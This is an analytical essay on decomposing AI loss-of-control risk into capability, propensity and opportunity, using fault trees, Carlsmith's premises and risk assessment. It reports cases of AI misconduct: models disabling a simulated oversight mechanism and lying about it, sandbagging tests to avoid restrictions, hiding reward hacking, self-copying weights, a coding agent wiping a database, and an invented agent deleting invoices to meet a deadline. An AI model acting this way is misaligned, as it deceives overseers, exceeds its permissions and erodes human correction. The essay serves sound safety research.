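# Breaking AI loss-of-control risk into causes that governments and developers can act on

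## What loss of control is and why its causes are separated

The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical advice on the report. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised concerns about loss of control in the early days of computing, and experts still disagree about how likely it is. Some expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before control is lost. Others think loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction.

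A government or an AI developer could learn little about what to do from a single probability of loss of control, even a good one. Researchers therefore break the risk into the conditions that contribute to it: what a system can do, what it tends to do, what it can access, who monitors it, and what pushes people to deploy it. They divide the risk differently, partly because they define loss of control differently and partly because they want to use the breakdown for different purposes.

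In an invented case, a small firm uses an AI agent (a system that takes many steps towards a goal with tools and little human direction) to close its monthly accounts. The agent has a password to the accounting system and a deadline of six o'clock on Friday, and nobody reviews its work. At half past five the books still do not balance. The agent deletes forty invoices that match no payment, so the books balance and the accounts go out on time. On Monday someone notices and restores the invoices from a backup.

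### Whether control can be regained

The firm arguably lost control of its agent under the definition in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The definition refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the firm plainly could not direct its agent reliably that Friday. This wording does not require the loss to last. The Code mentions difficulty of reversal only as a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risks in general.

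The international reports make recovery part of the definition. In the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a loss of control left "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this didn't settle whether an incident counted if recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 edition, which Stix helped write, includes such cases by describing recovery as "extremely costly or impossible". Restoring a backup is neither, so on this reading the firm's incident was not a loss of control.

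Definitions also vary in whose control matters. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) uses a human operator's ability to prevent or constrain undesired outcomes as its test. The international definition is stricter than either because it requires that the system be outside "anyone's" control. If a thief took over the office agent, the firm would lose control of it, but this would not meet the international definition because the thief would have control.

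Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never establishes what control is. The objection is slightly overstated, since the 2025 international report defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Chin and colleagues define control by results, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their sense, a firm whose accounts come out wrong every month has lost control even if it can switch off its AI agent at any time. People can lose this kind of control without an AI gaining anything, and systems far below superintelligence can cause the loss. The definition is too broad to define the catastrophic risk, since by Chin and colleagues' own account such losses have existed for a long time, but it draws attention to losses that definitions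 centred on a rebellious machine tend to miss.

### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. It may do this because someone instructed it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control. They hand over important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. Both descriptions follow the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which has the fullest account of them.

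The office agent would move towards active loss of control if it switched off the change log before deleting the invoices. Passive loss of control could happen without any misbehaviour. The agent's accounts might be correct for two years, and the firm might not replace its bookkeeper when she leaves. By the third year, no one at the firm could close a month's accounts without the agent or tell whether its figures were right. The causes would be the firm's lost skills and whatever made it cheaper not to keep them, including competitive pressure, while the agent's own tendencies would hardly matter.

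Most breakdowns of the risk deal with active loss of control. Bengio and colleagues set the passive kind aside in a footnote, and Uuk and colleagues exclude it from their assessment. So when a breakdown says the system must have a harmful tendency, that requirement applies only to active loss of control.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a related distinction between adversarial and accidental loss of control because the two call for different responses. Accidental loss of control includes over-dependence, as in the bookkeeper example, and groups of AI systems that interact faster than people can intervene. Cutting the connections between systems should end an accident, so automatic circuit-breakers suit it, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. An adversarial system adapts to whatever people do to it, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series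 of escalating measures instead.

### Three degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to define how severe and lasting an event must be to count as loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price. They then plotted each scenario by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the system from doing more and halting what it has already set in motion.

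They use "deviation" for events that do some harm and are easy to contain. The forty invoices are an example, as are two real cases they cite: a coding system that wiped a production database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought an item when its user had only asked for the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main case. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage, the inflation-adjusted level at which a US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Eight of the 12 scenarios were classified as bounded and four as strict.

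None of the scenarios was classified as deviation, and Stix and colleagues take this as one reason not to count deviation as loss of control at all, even under the EU Code's loose wording. This is weak support because they had kept only scenarios with an outcome they could price, and they concede that extinction is unusually easy to price. Their better reason is that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one wiped database does not.

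The graph also cannot show an event that is terrible but brief, or one that is mild but impossible to stop, because Stix and colleagues lacked separate data and used the same dollar estimate for both axes. Computer viruses are an example of the second kind. The 2025 international report notes that they have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

Which causes deserve attention depends on the degree of loss of control a person has in mind. For the forty invoices, the causes that matter are the password, the missing reviewer and the quality of the backup. Now suppose that ten thousand firms run the same model, all close their books on the same Friday, and supplier payments seize up across a country. One firm's reviewer makes almost no difference to that. The number of firms that depend on one model matters a great deal, and so does how quickly anyone can see the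 pattern and cut the agents off. At the strict end, where nobody can regain control, measures that start after the event has begun can't help. Gruetzemacher makes this point about the word "impossible" in the international definition, and argues that the only useful work is earlier work that makes infrastructure harder to seize, so that recovery is very costly instead of impossible.

### The basic vocabulary

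Six terms recur in most ways of dividing the risk.

| Term | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What an AI system can do when it tries | The agent can work out that deleting invoices balances the books, and can do it |
| Propensity | How often, and in what conditions, a system uses its capabilities against what its developers or users want | It deletes invoices in 20 of every 1,000 month-ends |
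| Affordances | The resources and openings for affecting the world that a system has | The password and the link to the accounting system |
| Permissions | What a system may do with its affordances | The account behind the password allows deletion, though the firm could make it read-and-match only |
| Oversight | The ability of people, or tools acting for them, to see what a system does and to stop or correct it in time | Nobody looks until Monday |
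| Incentives | What pushes people to deploy a system or to skimp on safeguards | The deadline, and the reviewer's salary that the firm saves |

Two broader terms build on these. Opportunity is what a system's surroundings allow it to do, given its access and any gaps in oversight. Deployment context is what a system is used for and the setting in which it runs. An agent that closes accounts for a florist has a different deployment context from the same agent at a central bank.

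The two international reports define misalignment as a propensity, whereas other writers use the word only for the unintended goals that may lie behind one. The distinction is worth keeping because the office agent could delete invoices through plain error, with no unintended goal. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* includes 14 capabilities and 10 propensities among its sources of risk. It also has a third list of 13 entries, which mixes affordances with the level of human oversight, the number of users and the security of the developer's infrastructure. Different people control different parts of that third list.

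### Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

The Code calls each of these entries a "systemic risk source", meaning a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". That definition could cover almost anything. Under a stricter test, a condition is a causal factor if changing it while holding the others fixed changes the chance of the bad outcome.

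Suppose a reviewer in the office would catch nine out of ten bad deletions before the accounts go out. If 20 of 1,000 month-ends go wrong without a reviewer, only 2 would go wrong with one, all else being equal. The missing reviewer is therefore a factor that makes a difference of 18. Withdrawing the permission to delete makes a difference of 20 if there is no reviewer, but only 2 if there is one. The size of a factor's effect thus depends on the other factors, and the effects do not add up to the total. Here 18 and 20 make 38, although only 20 month-ends went wrong. Attributing 40% of a risk to poor oversight therefore involves an assumption about all the other factors, which should be stated.

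"The rest" should include only what the change does not itself bring about. If the deadline moves from Friday to Monday, the manager may find time to look over the accounts. Someone who moved the deadline but assumed there was still no review would conclude that the deadline did not matter, and would miss that it had prevented the review. The deadline may also make shortcuts more frequent if it appears in the agent's instructions. A condition like this, which worsens several factors at once so that they tend to fail together, is called a common cause.

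A firm with enough time could run this comparison for invoices, but nobody can run it for loss of control in the full sense, because that would require comparing many worlds. Stix and colleagues write that constraining a system's affordances and permissions is likely, "all else being equal", to reduce the risk, severity and persistence of harm. This is plausible and has the right form for a causal claim, but it rests on reasoning about how access works rather than on counted outcomes.

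### Explaining, predicting and choosing where to act

On Monday, the firm's owner wants to know what went wrong. Several answers are true, because the password, the permission, the deadline, the absence of staff and the agent's own ability all pass the test. An explanation can include conditions that nobody could have changed.

An insurer who covers a thousand such firms instead wants to know how often this will happen, and for that a sign is as useful as a cause. If firms with untidy filing have more deleted invoices, the insurer can charge them more without knowing why. But prediction requires rates and some account of how the conditions combine, and research on loss of control offers little of either. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on eight properties of AI systems, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, but they assessed each property separately and did not model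 their joint contribution. Bengio and colleagues also warn that capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well.

The office manager has to decide what to change before next month, and so needs levers. A lever is a factor that a named actor can change on purpose, together with the means of changing it. The Friday deletions could not have happened if the model lacked the capability to make them, but the manager did not train the model and cannot make it less capable. Capability may be a lever for the model's developer, but an agent too weak to alter the books might also be too weak to close them. Changing the password every month would be easy for the manager but would not help, because the agent would receive each new password and 20 month-ends in 1,000 would still go wrong. Withdrawing the agent's permission to delete takes a few minutes and prevents all 20.

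Researchers sometimes divide the risk according to what people can act on. Stix and colleagues call a framework based on capabilities and propensities "intuitive and ideal", but they don't use it because researchers disagree about which capabilities matter and at what level they become dangerous. They instead use deployment context, affordances and permissions, which people can limit today. That is a good reason to act on these factors first, but it does not show how much of the risk they account for.

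## Three conditions that must coincide: capability, propensity and opportunity

In the most widely used breakdown of the risk, active loss of control requires three conditions at once. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them in ways that lead to a loss of control, and people must deploy them in settings where the systems "have or can gain" the access and opportunity to cause harm. A model does not pose this danger if it could switch off its monitoring but never tries, or if it keeps trying but always fails.

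Separating the three conditions helps to show what people disagree about. According to Bengio and colleagues, people disagree about how likely loss of control is because they disagree about future capabilities, propensities and deployment. One sceptic may expect that AI systems will never be capable enough, and another that companies will keep them out of sensitive settings. Both might give the same low probability, but different evidence would change their minds.

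### Capability

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that could matter and say the list is incomplete. They define each one by what a system observably does, so they take no position on whether AI systems are conscious. The right-hand column below adds an example of each.

| Capability | Meaning | How it could weaken control |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, using tools, delegating, and reaching goals in spite of obstacles | The system works for weeks without anyone's help |
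| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others, including about the system's own aims and actions | Supervisors believe that nothing is wrong |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | The system predicts what a supervisor will check |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself, about how people can modify it, and about its context | It behaves well only during tests |
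| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it | Nobody sees what it does |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to do or believe something | An employee gives it a password |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself | Other copies survive when someone shuts one down |

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of such capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The clearest signs were of an ability to undermine oversight. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would bring restrictions. OpenAI's o3, given a set of unrealistic tasks,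 wrote "Possibly this is a clue for a policy test" in its reasoning.

Agents were further from being able to work independently for long periods. They could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but on longer tasks they failed and lost track of their progress. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, a key step in replicating themselves. In one laboratory study, though, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. Loss of control would require a system to combine several of these capabilities over a long period in the real world, which systems at the time could not do.

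Those findings are best taken as a minimum, because they describe the systems of early 2026. The length of task that agents could handle had been doubling every seven months, a rate that more than triples it in a year. In July, the second *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown significantly increased cyber capabilities. This matters for loss of control because a system that can attack other computers may be able to stop people from shutting it down.

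Loss of control requires certain capabilities, so one way to reduce the risk is to test for them and pace development accordingly. Most leading developers now test new models for some of these capabilities. If a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer can slow down, withhold the model or strengthen safeguards before releasing it. But there is no consensus on where the thresholds should be. A system that is good at deception and situational awareness could also use both to hide its other capabilities from testers, a problem specific to this risk. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues add that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

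### Propensity

Bengio and colleagues write that someone might direct an AI system to undermine human control out of malice, emotional attachment to AI systems, or a belief that people should have less control over AI. The more common concern is misalignment, which can arise in at least two ways.

One source of harmful propensities is goal misspecification, in which developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Another source is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

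Both problems begin in training, so developers would try to prevent them there. They could, for instance, put the coin in many places from the start. But training against bad behaviour can also teach a system to conceal it. The first *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that exploited flaws in how its programming work was scored and wrote "let's hack" as it did so. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them.

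It is therefore hard to tell whether training has worked. Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, another Anthropic model, and found that its output often stated that it was being tested. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. If the model behaved well, that might have been because its propensities were good or only because it recognised the test.

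### Opportunity

Bengio and colleagues call the third condition an enabling deployment environment and highlight three of its features: access, permissions and criticality. The first two correspond to the affordances and permissions of the office agent. Criticality is the importance of the systems that the AI interacts with, such as an energy grid, a financial system or a cloud computing platform. An AI system with access to cloud infrastructure might be able to create new computing resources or copy its own weights elsewhere, while a customer service chatbot lacks that opportunity.

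Oversight belongs under the same condition, although it is not one of the three features. A monitor that stops a harmful action in time removes the opportunity for harm, just as withholding a password does.

Developers can reduce opportunity by limiting an agent's access and improving oversight. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues set out ten principles for managing agents. The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and others include human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. A company can apply such limits without retraining the model. But an agent with less access is also less useful, which Bengio and colleagues present as a trade-off for policymakers.

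### Origins in the study of crime

The three conditions resemble the means, motive and opportunity that detectives look for in a suspect. Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) built a general model of behaviour on the same idea in *The behaviour change wheel*. They looked for the smallest number of conditions that would account for a behaviour, to help design better public health programmes, such as those that help people stop smoking.

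Michie and colleagues built their model of behaviour from capability, opportunity and motivation, and took support from two unrelated traditions that had reached much the same answer. A 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists in the United States had agreed that a behaviour requires the necessary skills, a strong intention, and surroundings that do not make it impossible. In US criminal law, by their account, a prosecutor has to show means, motive and opportunity. That overstates the law, since prosecutors rarely have to prove a motive, but the three are a familiar guide to evidence.

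The model's definition of motivation includes habits and emotional responses as well as conscious goals. This broad definition makes the model easier to apply to AI, because researchers can measure how often a system behaves in a certain way without settling whether it wants anything.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on this model and on a theory of crime that Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979. In that theory, a burglary needs someone willing and able to commit it, a suitable target, and nobody around who could protect the target. More empty houses can therefore mean more burglaries even if the number of burglars stays the same. Huang and colleagues conclude that harmful conduct rarely has a single cause and arises when motive, ability and weak control come together, and they have built a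 three-part risk score for AI models on that basis. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also uses means, motive and opportunity as the framework for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), as does Anthropic in a risk report published in February 2026.

Different frameworks use different names for much the same factors.

| Framework | What the system or person can do | What it tends to do | What the surroundings allow |
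|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, international report | Sufficient capabilities | Harmful propensity | Enabling deployment environment |
| Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, Singapore Consensus | Control-undermining capabilities | Propensities | No single term |
| Michie and colleagues | Capability | Motivation | Opportunity |
| METR | Means | Motive | Opportunity: whether attempts could succeed, given safeguards |
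| Huang and colleagues | Harm-enabling capability | Misaligned motive | Monitoring evasion (a loose match) |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities | Propensities | Affordances, human oversight and other entries in its third list |

The matches are weakest in the last column. Huang and colleagues define monitoring evasion largely as something a model does, and they include deception, persuasion and situational awareness, all of which Bengio and colleagues count as capabilities. Someone who combined the two frameworks without noticing this overlap would count the same abilities twice and might leave out the password and the missing reviewer.

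"Motive" and "propensity" also differ, since an agent that deletes invoices through plain error has a propensity to delete them but no motive.

### Why removing one condition should be enough

If loss of control requires all three conditions, then it can be no more likely than the least likely of them:

Pr(loss of control) ≤ the smallest of Pr(capability), Pr(propensity) and Pr(opportunity)

If there is a 5% chance that any AI system will ever get enough opportunity, loss of control is at most 5% likely, however capable and badly disposed the systems are. This limit holds whether or not the three conditions are independent. It is the strongest argument for the three-part division, because it means people don't have to solve every problem. Strict limits on access could prevent a loss of control even if nobody learns how to train reliably good propensities, and good propensities could prevent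 one even if access is impossible to limit.

Removing a condition is hard in practice because a single system that meets all three could start a loss of control, so people would have to remove one condition from every system that meets the other two. A developer that trains a good propensity into a model improves every unmodified copy, but access limits work only where each company that deploys the model applies them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, make both approaches harder, because a user could retrain one to behave badly and then connect it to whatever they like. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put these models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones.

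Most real measures also reduce a condition without removing it, so how much they help depends on the other two conditions. The office reviewer, for example, prevented 18 bad month-ends when the agent could delete invoices and none when it could not.

The three conditions may be necessary for loss of control without being sufficient, because a system that meets them all might still make a mistake, or people might contain it. Bengio and colleagues do not describe the conditions quite consistently, first saying they "would need to be present" for loss of control and later that they "would allow" it. The first description supports removing a condition to prevent loss of control, but only the second would justify expecting it wherever all three are present.

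### What changed in the Singapore Consensus

In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that assessing the risk of loss of control depends "heavily" on assessing and forecasting capabilities that undermine control. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues changed "heavily" to "partly" in the 2026 edition. Both editions also recommend assessing propensity, and they list the same capabilities, from evading oversight to seizing money and computing power. The 2026 edition gives more attention to early warning signs and to routes to loss of control that do not begin with a system turning against its developers.

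Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call the early warning signs precursor capabilities. They include autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown, and an agent's ability to improve the software built around its model. Researchers can measure each one for a given model, task and budget, which makes the assessment less speculative. The results are evidence about individual capabilities, and the 2026 edition states explicitly that they do not show that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

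One of the added routes is deliberate release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point to projects such as Conway and Moltbook, in which agents already act with a high degree of autonomy and have even earned cryptocurrency to pay their running costs. They report credible fears that some systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Someone who releases an agent on purpose supplies the opportunity and may also supply the propensity. Because that person has chosen not to limit the agent's access, protection has to come from elsewhere, such as better security on the computers the agent might reach.

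The other added route is gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems slowly gain more economic, cultural and governmental influence. This passive loss of control can happen without any system having a harmful propensity, so a check for the three conditions could miss it.

The 2026 edition's section on the risk also drops a passage on expert disagreement, in which views ranged from loss of control being implausible to its being likely within several years. It drops a proposal to estimate how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed as well. Bengio and colleagues still reported wide disagreement in February 2026, so the removal of the passage on disagreement does not mean that experts now agree.

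Both editions state, in the same words, that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, and both cite the international report. The claim in the July 2026 edition is therefore weak evidence about that summer's models.

### When capability creates opportunity

The main objection to the three-part division is that the conditions overlap. A sufficiently capable system could create its own opportunity by stealing a password, persuading an employee to extend its permissions or breaking into another network. Several capabilities in the table above, including persuasion and oversight evasion, are partly abilities to get access or escape supervision.

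In the office, withdrawing the agent's permission to delete invoices prevented all 20 bad month-ends. Suppose the firm now upgrades to a stronger model that can read the shared inbox. In 10 of those 20 cases, the agent finds an administrator's password there and deletes the invoices anyway. Withdrawing the permission now prevents only the other 10, although the firm has given the agent no new permissions.

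Capability may affect propensity as well. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviours that their training mistakenly rewards. Oversight and propensity are also linked, because developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. If the same training fault affects both the agent and its AI supervisor, it is a common cause of unsafe propensities and failed oversight.

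Existing accounts of the three conditions partly allow for interactions between them. The definition by Bengio and colleagues uses the phrase "have or can gain", which covers access that a system could get for itself. In the model by Michie and colleagues, capability and opportunity can both influence motivation, and behaviour can change all three, so anyone planning an intervention should look for its knock-on effects. Huang and colleagues multiply their three scores to reflect the need for all three factors, and they acknowledge that this leaves the finer interactions for further study.

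The reply is right about the logic. A fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen, and smothering it works even though a hot fire draws in its own air. But the reply makes opportunity much harder to assess. If opportunity includes any access a system could gain, a list of its passwords and permissions is not enough, and someone has to find out what that particular model could do with them. The office manager's change removed the opportunity for the old model but only halved the damage from the new one, so a company that relies on access limits has to test them again with each more capable model. If a system could turn almost any connection to people or networks into wider access, limits that left such a connection open would no longer remove the opportunity, and safety would depend mainly on the system's propensities.

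## Chains of probabilities and fault trees

The three conditions give only an upper bound on the probability of loss of control, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention may want an estimate. Some researchers therefore assign a probability to each step towards a catastrophe and combine the probabilities.

The steps do not have to be independent for this to work. Each probability only has to take the earlier steps as given:

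Pr(A, B and C) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) × Pr(C given A and B)

Suppose AI systems have a 50% chance of becoming capable enough to undermine human control, and systems this capable would have an 80% chance of finding an opportunity to do so, partly because they could create their own. The chance of both is then 40%. A weaker system might have only a 20% chance of finding an opportunity, but the calculation does not use that figure.

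### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to the risk that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

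In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, about the same six premises. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
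| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 40% |
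| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for doubting each premise. Collections of specialised systems might do most of the work that seems to call for APS systems. Developers might train away most of the power-seeking they can observe, and ordinary testing might reveal much of the rest. He expected smaller accidents to come first, so the fourth premise requires people to respond badly to them. A trillion dollars of damage, which he put at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from disempowering everyone.

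Capability, propensity and opportunity all fall within the third and fourth premises of Carlsmith's chain. He says that whether a system seeks power depends on its capabilities, its objectives and the circumstances it meets. His chain also includes the incentives that come before deployment and people's attempts to correct the problem afterwards.

The fifth premise describes loss of control in the strict sense, and the sixth is a judgement about how bad it would be. Multiplying the probabilities of only the first four premises gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters, so they nearly agree on the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Including the fifth lowers the figures to 5.4% and 0.5%. Most of their disagreement about loss of control is therefore about whether people could still stop AI systems that had already done enormous damage.

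The superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their six figures. The two can differ because each figure is a median across forecasters, and the product of medians does not generally equal the median of the forecasters' own products. The wording of the premises also matters, since the same exercise produced an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then.

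Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but did not publish new figures for the individual premises.

These forecasts are old, and the first two premises have largely come true since. By late 2026, the strongest AI systems outperform leading human experts on some research problems and can plan and carry out long tasks. Companies compete to sell them as agents. Few people would now give the first premise only 65%, though someone could still argue that these systems do not understand power well enough to count as APS systems. If both premises are true, Carlsmith's other four figures multiply to 9.9% and the superforecasters' to 0.3%.

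Those two results are not updated forecasts. Systems that arrive decades before 2070 leave less time to learn how to make them safe, which might make the third premise more likely, and more years in which the fourth could come true. The third premise is still disputed, and no AI system has yet sought power in a way that caused anything close to a trillion dollars of damage.

### How a fault tree works

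Carlsmith's chain describes one route to catastrophe. Engineers use fault trees when there may be several. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree works forwards from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, to its possible outcomes. A 1975 US government study of nuclear reactor safety was the first large-scale use of both methods to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

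Two kinds of gate connect the failures. Under an AND gate, all of them must happen, so their probabilities multiply as in a chain. Under an OR gate, any one is enough. If two independent failures have probabilities a and b, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, takes control and causes a global catastrophe. An AND gate near the top joins six conditions. The model also includes decision nodes for actions people could take, with arrows to the events those actions might influence.

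| Condition | Interventions attached to it |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce superintelligence | None |
| People build a "seed AI" that can begin the process | Boards that review risky research |
| Containment fails | Built-in restrictions on the AI, other AI systems that restrain it, enhanced human abilities, review boards |
| Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail | Encouragement of safety research |
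| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | None |

The model includes no interventions for half of the conditions, although they help explain the catastrophe.

The tree has OR gates further down. People could build a seed AI by emulating a whole human brain, by designing something new, or in some other way. Brain emulation has an AND gate, because researchers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run it. Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from the review boards to each kind of project, because a board might have more influence over a large dedicated laboratory than over an AI that emerged from existing networks.

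Barrett and Baum did not always know which gate to use. One safety measure might be applied before an AI starts improving itself and another while it does so. The AI's goals might be safe if either measure works, or only if both do. Suppose each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing. The chance of unsafe goals is then 9% if one working measure is enough and 51% if both are needed. They marked such places "AND/OR?" and proposed giving each possibility a probability. With even odds between the two, the chance of unsafe goals would be 30%.

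Their account of containment shows how easy it is to confuse "and" gates with "or" gates. They write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then restate this with "and". The "and" version fits their definition, because if the limits hold, there is no superintelligence to contain. With the same 30% figures, using "or" by mistake would multiply that part of the risk by more than five.

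Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree because they considered the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Their model also covers only one kind of disaster, and they wrote before large language models arrived. The model is more useful as an example of the method than as a picture of the risk in 2026.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers call the wider practice probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways a system can fail, trace the consequences and estimate how likely and severe each one is. For a nuclear reactor, they normally know the parts and have records of how often pumps and valves break. AI developers have no comparable list of the ways a general-purpose model can fail, because users can put it to almost any task, its internal reasoning is hard to inspect, and its errors may look like good answers.

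Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, changed the method in three ways to deal with this. First, assessors search for hazards by going through a taxonomy instead of starting from a few familiar scenarios. Its four main categories are capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and the parts of society that could suffer harm. For each entry, assessors ask what could go wrong because the system is good at something and what could go wrong because it is bad at it. The office agent, for example, could cause trouble because it is capable enough to find a password or because it misreads an invoice.

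The second change is that assessors trace paths in both directions, forwards from a feature of the system to a possible harm and backwards from a harm to whatever would make it possible. The third is that they place each risk in a band and write down their assumptions and doubts, because they lack the failure records that would justify an exact probability. They follow a workbook, which compiles the results into a report card.

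The main advantage over Barrett and Baum's tree is a more thorough search. A team that starts from well-known scenarios may miss a combination that no existing scenario covers. But propensity is not one of the four main categories, so assessors have to include it somewhere else. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them, so this is not an independent assessment.

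Other work from 2025, by Malcolm Murray (also a co-author of the 2026 paper) and colleagues, quantifies the risk of separate scenarios. They multiply how often someone attempts an attack by the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do. They ask experts how much AI changes each quantity, then run many simulations to get a range for the yearly damage. They have applied this method to cyberattacks, for which security specialists have a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Jackson and colleagues note that no such catalogue exists for loss of control, and that the lack of past cases makes it hard to know which scenarios are missing.

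A model that leaves out scenarios tends to underestimate the total risk. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper thought that many current methods might therefore produce only lower bounds. Adding detail within a scenario makes correlations harder to account for, because a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

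### What the arithmetic implies for levers

In a pure chain, halving any probability halves the total. If better training methods cut the probability of Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 20%, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving the probability of the fifth premise, also 40%, through better emergency plans would have the same effect, as would halving that of the sixth, which starts at 95%.

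Governments and developers therefore cannot rank the levers from the product alone. They also need to know what each reduction would cost and whether anyone could achieve it. If halving one premise costs $1 billion and halving another costs $10 billion, the first gives ten times as much risk reduction per dollar. Some premises cannot feasibly be made less likely. If APS systems already exist, nobody can now make it impossible to build them, although governments may still be able to limit how many people do.

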